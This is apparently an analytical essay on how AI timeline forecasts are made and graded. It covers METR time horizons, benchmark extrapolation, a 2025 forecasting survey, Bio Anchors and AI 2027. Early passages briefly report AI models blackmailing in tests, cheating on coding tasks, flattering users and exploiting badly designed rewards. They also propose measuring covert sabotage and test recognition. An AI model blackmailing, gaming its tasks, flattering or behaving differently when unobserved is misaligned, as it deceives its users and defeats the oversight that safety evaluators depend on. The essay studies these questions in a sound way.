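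S.K. is right that a harmless chatbot proves little if both theories predict harmless chatbots. But Yudkowsky and Soares also count misbehaviour in current models as support for their theory, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, so good behaviour would have to count against it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 60 percent chance of being right, and thinks current models have a 90 percent chance of misbehaving if it is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing misbehaviour should raise their confidence in the theory to 69 percent, while seeing good behaviour should lower it to 27 percent.

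In practice, the theory seems to fit opposite outcomes. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that companies may well get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". That may be true, but it means that neither the failure nor its repair would count against the theory.

Misbehaviour by AI systems is also weak support for Yudkowsky's theory if everyone expected it. Another forum reader described a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for moving closer and forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Researchers knew that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards before Yudkowsky's institute existed, so his theory isn't the only one that predicts more of it.

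The rival account is flexible too. Barnett and colleagues say that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all human behaviours, so the evidence favours human-like drives over alien ones. But people are also honest, kind and murderous, so it is hard to think of an AI behaviour that this account would rule out.

### How to test a claim that has no date

No amount of waiting can disprove the claim that "AGI will arrive at some time", though AGI's arrival would prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability his standard for science, used claims of this form as examples of what observation cannot refute. Waiting should still lower a forecaster's confidence, but a forecaster who never gave a range of dates can keep the same confidence indefinitely.

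"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has the opposite problem. Building a superintelligence and surviving would refute it, but nobody would be left to record that it was true. The claim is strictly falsifiable, but its supporters want to forbid the experiment that would test it. Even survival might not settle the matter. If a superintelligence had existed for a year without hurting anyone, the claim's supporters could say that it was waiting to act. They would need to state in advance how long after construction the catastrophe should come, which is still a claim about timing, but counted from construction instead of from today.

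Without that experiment, people can test the claim only through its intermediate predictions. Scientists did this with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. Palladium reports that smoke from oil fires in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that stratospheric smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. Oil wells and forests are imperfect substitutes for cities, but the fires provided some evidence about the theory without a nuclear war.

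The equivalent for AI would be a prediction that the two camps disagree about now. Each could predict how often models will sabotage their work when they believe nobody is watching, and whether this will become more or less common as models improve. It could also help to predict which of two events will come first, such as models learning to recognise safety tests before researchers can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. S.K. thinks the best models probably recognise tests already, so that prediction might be graded soon.

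Intermediate predictions need exact wording. In 2021 Yudkowsky mostly suspected that gains from scaling up "the exact GPT architecture" with existing training methods would level off not far beyond GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but companies also changed the training methods, adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Supporters can therefore answer critics who call the prediction wrong by saying it was never tested.

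Forecasters who won't say when an event will happen can still give a date by which they expect it to have happened. Someone who is 95 percent sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 has said almost nothing about whether it will arrive by 2030, but would have to admit they were probably wrong if it hadn't arrived by 2100.

### What Yudkowsky has said about years

Yudkowsky used to give dates. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for an AI improving itself into superintelligence was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". He admits all this in the 2021 essay, at the prompting of a colleague who read a draft, but he objects to treating his early mistakes as proof that nobody can do better.

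In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan later asked Yudkowsky what would top his to-do list if he were King of the World. Yudkowsky answered that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long, and that "we'd still be working to an unknown deadline".

By 2021 he considered naming particular years harmful. He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that dates were bad for people's mental health. He also thought that a long report with careful error ranges makes its numbers seem more reliable than they are. He won't publish a probability distribution, but in the same essay he concedes that his behaviour seems to imply a median "well before 2050". He guesses, with three question marks, that if AGI comes from methods as inefficient as today's, it will probably come before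 2040, because by then someone should have found better ones. He also advises planning for no more than two years' warning.

The philosopher Toby Ord is just as unsure of the date but still publishes a number. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world, but said he couldn't rule out its arrival in the next nine months. He also warned that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick whichever date suits them. Ord's critics can check his forecast against events and ask him to revise it, which is harder to do with "well before 2050". Yudkowsky is right, though, that readers may remember 2038 and forget the uncertainty.

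Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about timing whenever they call for urgent action. The book's website says that "humanity should react soon", because nobody knows how much more warning there will be. They can call for urgency without holding a short median, since a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would justify a great deal of effort even if the most likely date were a century away. But they must believe that the near-term risk is more than negligible, and the existence of many routes to superintelligence can't establish that. Someone certain that superintelligence was 200 years off could accept everything the book says about its dangers and still see no reason to sign a treaty this decade.

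## Dates from trend extrapolation, and how they have turned out

Forecasters who name a year for a dangerous AI capability often use *trend extrapolation*. They pick a measure of AI ability that has been rising, fit a curve to past results, choose the level they would call dangerous, and find the year in which the curve reaches it. This requires no theory of why AI improves, only the assumption that it will keep improving at the same rate. But forecasters can't get the dangerous level from the curve, so they have to determine it some other way.

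### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind tracks the *time horizon* of AI systems, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI then tries every task about six times, a program marks the attempts, and METR fits a curve to the results:

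chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *β* controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's note on its modelling choices (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a forecaster who requires 80 percent reliability must add two doubling times to the forecast date.

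People often misread time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

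Kwa, West and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and less than three months later Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

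On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months.

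### Turning the curve into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose a forecaster starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours at the end of November 2025. She decides that AI becomes dangerous when it can do a month of skilled work, or 160 hours, half the time. That is 32 times the starting level, or five doublings. The table shows her date and how it changes if she uses a different doubling time or required level.

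| Required horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| One working month (160 hours) | October 2028 | July 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | December 2030 | October 2028 |

A forecaster who sets the danger level at a horizon of one month of work and believes in the slow trend gets the same date, October 2028, as one who sets it at a year of work and believes in the fast trend. If the horizon reaches a month in July 2027 and nothing terrible happens, only the first forecaster learns that their danger level was wrong.

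The date also depends on the starting point. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 3.6 doublings. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the date by more than a year at the fast pace and more than two years at the slow one.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. She also expected METR to struggle to build tasks hard enough to test that guess.

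The trend was too slow at the start of 2026, but in 2025 it had been a better guide than a plausible causal argument for faster progress. ryan_greenblatt recalls that some people expected a large increase in reinforcement learning to bring an eight-hour horizon by about August 2025, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours.

### Combining many benchmarks into one curve

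A single benchmark makes a poor basis for a long forecast, because the best models soon score close to 100 percent and the curve goes flat. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve:

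score = 1 / [1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))]

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The team chose the values that best fitted 1,324 known scores, without using the models' release dates. The method can compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the best score would reach about 4.4 by October 2028.

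A score of 4.4 is hard to interpret, so the team converted it into a time horizon, using models that METR had also measured. Their formula is e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes, where *C* is the score, and their estimate for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. For a score of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks, so the 17 weeks must be closer to round-the-clock weeks than to working ones. The range is wide because small errors in the score become large errors in the horizon. An extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by about 45 percent.

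Ho and colleagues call their projection naive because it ignores what is driving the trend. As a deliberately hard test, they extrapolated the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before companies released the first reasoning models. The resulting projection was slightly too low over the following year. Two lines also fit their data better than one, with growth of 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards.

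The pace may have changed again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an estimate by METR that Anthropic's pace is now twice what it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If every leading company had moved at twice 0.69 units a year since October 2025, the best models would reach 4.4 around January 2027, almost two years ahead of the projection. At 3 times that rate they would reach it around August 2026, and at 1.3 times around September 2027. These dates are based on one company's progress, so they are better evidence that the earlier projection is out of date than of when the best models will reach 4.4.

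### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the beginning of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI later analysed the answers with the survey's organisers. Most of the 421 participants came through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. These views were far from typical, and if they distorted the forecasts, they would probably have led participants to predict too much progress.

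OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so two of the starting scores changed a great deal partway through.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems, with human experts at 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
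| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact and two more were within 13 points, but the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen participants' explanations and suggests two reasons for the miss. Some participants didn't extrapolate from existing scores and simply felt that the test was hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

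The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3 were about 30 percent too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high. The outcomes are also less clear-cut than they look, because the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of those ranges contained it. That is good calibration, though five questions about related skills in a single year are a small test.

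The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models under its safety policy.

| Risk | Change in level | Median probability | Did it happen in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

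The forecasts for the weapons category were too low, mainly because of biology. Under OpenAI's policy, a model would be rated high if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many participants argued that new threats were beyond the models, and Epoch AI thinks that was right. But the participants also doubted that models would help beginners much, and by the end of the year GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition. Their reasoning about beginners turned out to be wrong, which is stronger evidence of a mistake than the 30 percent alone.

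Revenue was the biggest surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting figure, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Only 58 percent of the 80 percent ranges for revenue contained the actual figure.

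But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2 percent, and the actual figure was about 0.6 percent.

The Cybench forecasters went wrong partly by ignoring a trend, and the revenue forecasters by trusting one. The survey also doesn't show whose long-range dates deserve more trust, because participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still expect AGI to be decades away because they think the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

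### Forecasts that were much too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had also given only a 9.3 percent chance to the progress AI made by mid-2025 on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, and 7.2 percent to its progress on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

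Those errors came mostly from judgement, not extrapolation. In 2022 nobody could have fitted a useful curve to AI's results at the Olympiad, because there were hardly any. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores are similarly hardest to forecast while every model is still near zero. A forecaster in that position can use a broader measure of progress or rely on intuition about the task's difficulty, and intuition led to poor forecasts here.

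Long-range forecasts have changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, went from about 50 years away to five. In the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can grade the forecasts yet, but the revisions are already a bad sign. Forecasters who can predict that their next revision will be towards an earlier date should make that revision now.

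A group that has underestimated progress for years may overcorrect, so today's dates aren't necessarily still too late. The people who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 overcorrected slightly.

### Does extrapolation usually beat expert judgement?

Researchers who study old technology forecasts have generally found that extrapolating trends helps, at least for predicting dates. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded a large collection of forecasts and compared the methods behind them. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more accurate than those from qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts from experts, however, were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened. The study concluded that experts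 are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late.

This is the best evidence from outside seismology for grading the event and the date separately. Its weakness is that experts and trend-fitters choose different things to predict, and an expert who makes safe predictions will be right more often without knowing more.

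Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that judges accepted about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributes the difference to the steady exponential improvement of the underlying hardware.

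Even a steady trend gets less reliable with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen over time. They went back to each past year, made a forecast from the data available then, and checked it against what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error after *τ* years is proportional to

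√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The *τ* is there because random good and bad years accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* is there because the forecaster has only estimated the slope, and a small error in it grows every year.

With seven years of data, about what METR's curve has, the typical forecast error is roughly twice as large three years ahead as one year ahead, and 4.6 times as large ten years ahead. These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so if the one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 6.5. The calculation assumes that the technology keeps improving at the same underlying rate, which a new training method or a legal limit on computing power would change.

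### The curve can hold while the danger level is wrong

Even if a forecaster gets the trend exactly right, she still has to know what a given horizon or score would let people do, and there is much less evidence on that.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data from 26 AI systems and found that, across the whole suite, the time a task takes a human matches its difficulty for an AI well. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

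They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, and they got almost the same curve when they estimated each AI's general ability in another way. They worry about extending it. The forecaster in the example above needs to know whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours, or whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks, and nobody knows this.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems to be more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At a four-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast date by about five months.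 ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Cotra doubts that very long time horizons mean much. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they routinely split a year-long project into pieces. If a year of work is made up of many short tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size by delegating to copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't work completely. To the extent that it does, anyone waiting for time horizons to reach a year would notice the danger too late.

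Other evidence suggests that the curve makes AI look more capable than it is. Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast pace. The comparison is rough because the inferred figures pass through two statistical conversions and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

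METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

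This gap delays some dangers more than others. Someone looking for flaws in software can often check automatically whether an attack worked, so progress on tasks like METR's is fairly direct evidence about hacking. Choosing a good research direction takes judgement that no program can score, so automated AI research may lag behind the trend. The evidence is weaker still for biological weapons, because METR's tasks are mostly computer work, and AI's high scores on virology questions did not carry over to novices' success in the 2025 laboratory trial.

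## Dates from models of how progress works, and how they have turned out

A *mechanistic model* computes a date from stated causes, such as computing power, better algorithms and the help AI gives to its own developers. Unlike a trend line, it can in principle predict a change of pace before it happens and let people check the causes one by one to find the mistake when its date turns out wrong. The best-known examples, Bio Anchors from 2020 and *AI 2027* from 2025, are old enough to grade in part, though the main event each one predicted has not happened yet.

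### A date from brains and computing power

Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors for the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that amount.
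3. Project how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year, from the falling price of computing and companies' growing willingness to spend.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the available computation is at least the required amount.

The first step is the hardest because nobody has trained such an AI, so Cotra used biology as a guide. Her lowest "anchor" was the computation a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood, and her highest was the computation all animal brains performed over evolutionary history. The anchors in between were estimates of the computation needed to train an AI about as powerful as a brain, and they varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan. She weighted and combined the anchors and got a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052.

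GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10^23 operations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the goal about twelve orders of magnitude higher. It draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

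If growth is steady, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth). The table uses this simplified version to show how much each mistake mattered.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Correct only the computing power | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Correct only the algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Correct both | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

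Cotra's own median was later than the date in the first row, partly because her full model has spending grow more slowly once training runs cost a noticeable share of the economy.

### One bad number

Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She made a small error by ignoring that companies would run each training job for longer. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200 percent a year.

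Cotra's main evidence was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. By 2019, programs needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has achieved. Later research suggested the opposite. It found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements.

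She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist cited this warning and argued that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that are little better than guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had entered single values instead of ranges, which made the result too confident. If she had allowed anything from 30 to 200 percent a year, even the simplified version above would have given dates from 2033 to 2042.

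In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. Correcting the old numbers therefore moved the date by thirteen years, three more than adding the new mechanism did.

Astral Codex Ten finds 2030 encouraging because it matches what many forecasters now believe, but that only shows that one forecast agrees with others. So far, people can check only the part of Bio Anchors that covers the supply of computation. Nobody can check its estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it. The extreme anchors mattered little because they roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one gives nearly the same date. The retrospective leaves open whether that was good design or luck. It also reports that the paradigm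 shift Yudkowsky expected to disrupt the calculation hasn't happened, though he was right to expect earlier dates.

### AI that speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centres its forecast on AI's own contribution to research. It is a story in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding to speed up research at an invented company, OpenBrain. The agents then acquire *research taste*, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and each generation helps build the next one sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that in the story AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

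At the end of December 2025 the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, published the AI Futures Model, a more careful version of the mathematics. It has three main milestones.

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, if it could have only one of them.
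- A *top-expert-dominating AI* matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

The model adds up the work that people and AIs do, computes how much that work improves the algorithms, uses the better algorithms to make the AIs more capable, and then repeats the calculation. Coding is only part of research, which weakens this loop. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI multiplies the coding she gets done by four. In a standard economic model with two equally important inputs, her output is multiplied by √4, so it only doubles. Her experiments also need chips, and faster coding doesn't produce more of them.

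The AI Futures Project's forecasting model left out some steps at first. In August 2026 the project added the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made a very fast takeoff less likely in the forecast.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The title *AI 2027* refers to the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 3 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029 and 8 to 2030. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, when her cumulative probability passes 50 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and so reported a bigger delay than there had been.

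The table gives median dates for AGI from two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026, with the new model | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

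The dates got later through 2025, in Lifland's case partly because of corrections to the group's earlier model, then got earlier again in spring 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 changed Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time, and it also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone moves his date about six months earlier.

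In August the dates moved only slightly. From then on the group stated explicitly that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so nobody will be able to grade them if governments slow AI down.

The biggest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 percent. The group now puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent, whereas Lifland's median ten months earlier was 2035.

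The authors have at least revised their forecasts in both directions, but a median that moves by several years within one year is a poor basis for any plan that depends on the date. Kokotajlo's median has been even more volatile. It was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, and 2027 by the end of 2022.

### A model with three numbers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also published a much simpler way to date the Automated Coder. Let *u* be the speedup that AI gives to a company's programmers. A speedup of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the forecaster tracks the excess, *u* − 1, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

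wait = doubling time × log₂[(speedup at full automation − 1) / (speedup today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 today, a speedup of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings or about 21 months. Figures from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are a speedup of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months. With these, the excess must grow from 3 to 19, which takes about nine months.

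| Speedup today | Doubling time | Speedup at full automation | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The level that counts as full automation affects the forecast date less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the full model, adds less than four months. Today's speedup matters much more, and people disagree widely about it. The 1.04 in the last row is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study that measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An earlier METR trial had found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI.

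Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 and 4 times with one from April 2026. The amount above 1, which would mean no speedup, grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second model was ahead of the company's usual trend. The two surveys also differ in design, since the first figure is a median from thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

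Employees who enjoy using AI may exaggerate. If they always report twice the real excess, the doubling time stays the same and the wait is only one doubling longer than forecast. The forecast goes badly wrong only if they exaggerate more each time, which is possible in a company where enthusiasm for AI is growing.

Kokotajlo was struck that dates based on speedup, time horizons and revenue nearly agreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured dates they already believed.

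### Keeping the story and rescaling its clock

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland describes the group's method for grading *AI 2027*. The forecaster writes a detailed story of the future, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving through the story, which is called the *pace multiplier*. The forecaster then keeps the story and moves its dates earlier or later to match.

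For example, the story has the leading AI company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was a third as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI's contribution to software research was well behind, mainly because the authors had decided they had overestimated it at the start.

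Overall, they estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the story's pace. In the story, the takeoff begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts until the end of that year. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months would become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the takeoff would begin in December 2027. The table applies the same arithmetic to other speeds.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
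|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2028 |

Growth in computing power and staff will probably slow before then, so the group moves the 65 percent dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

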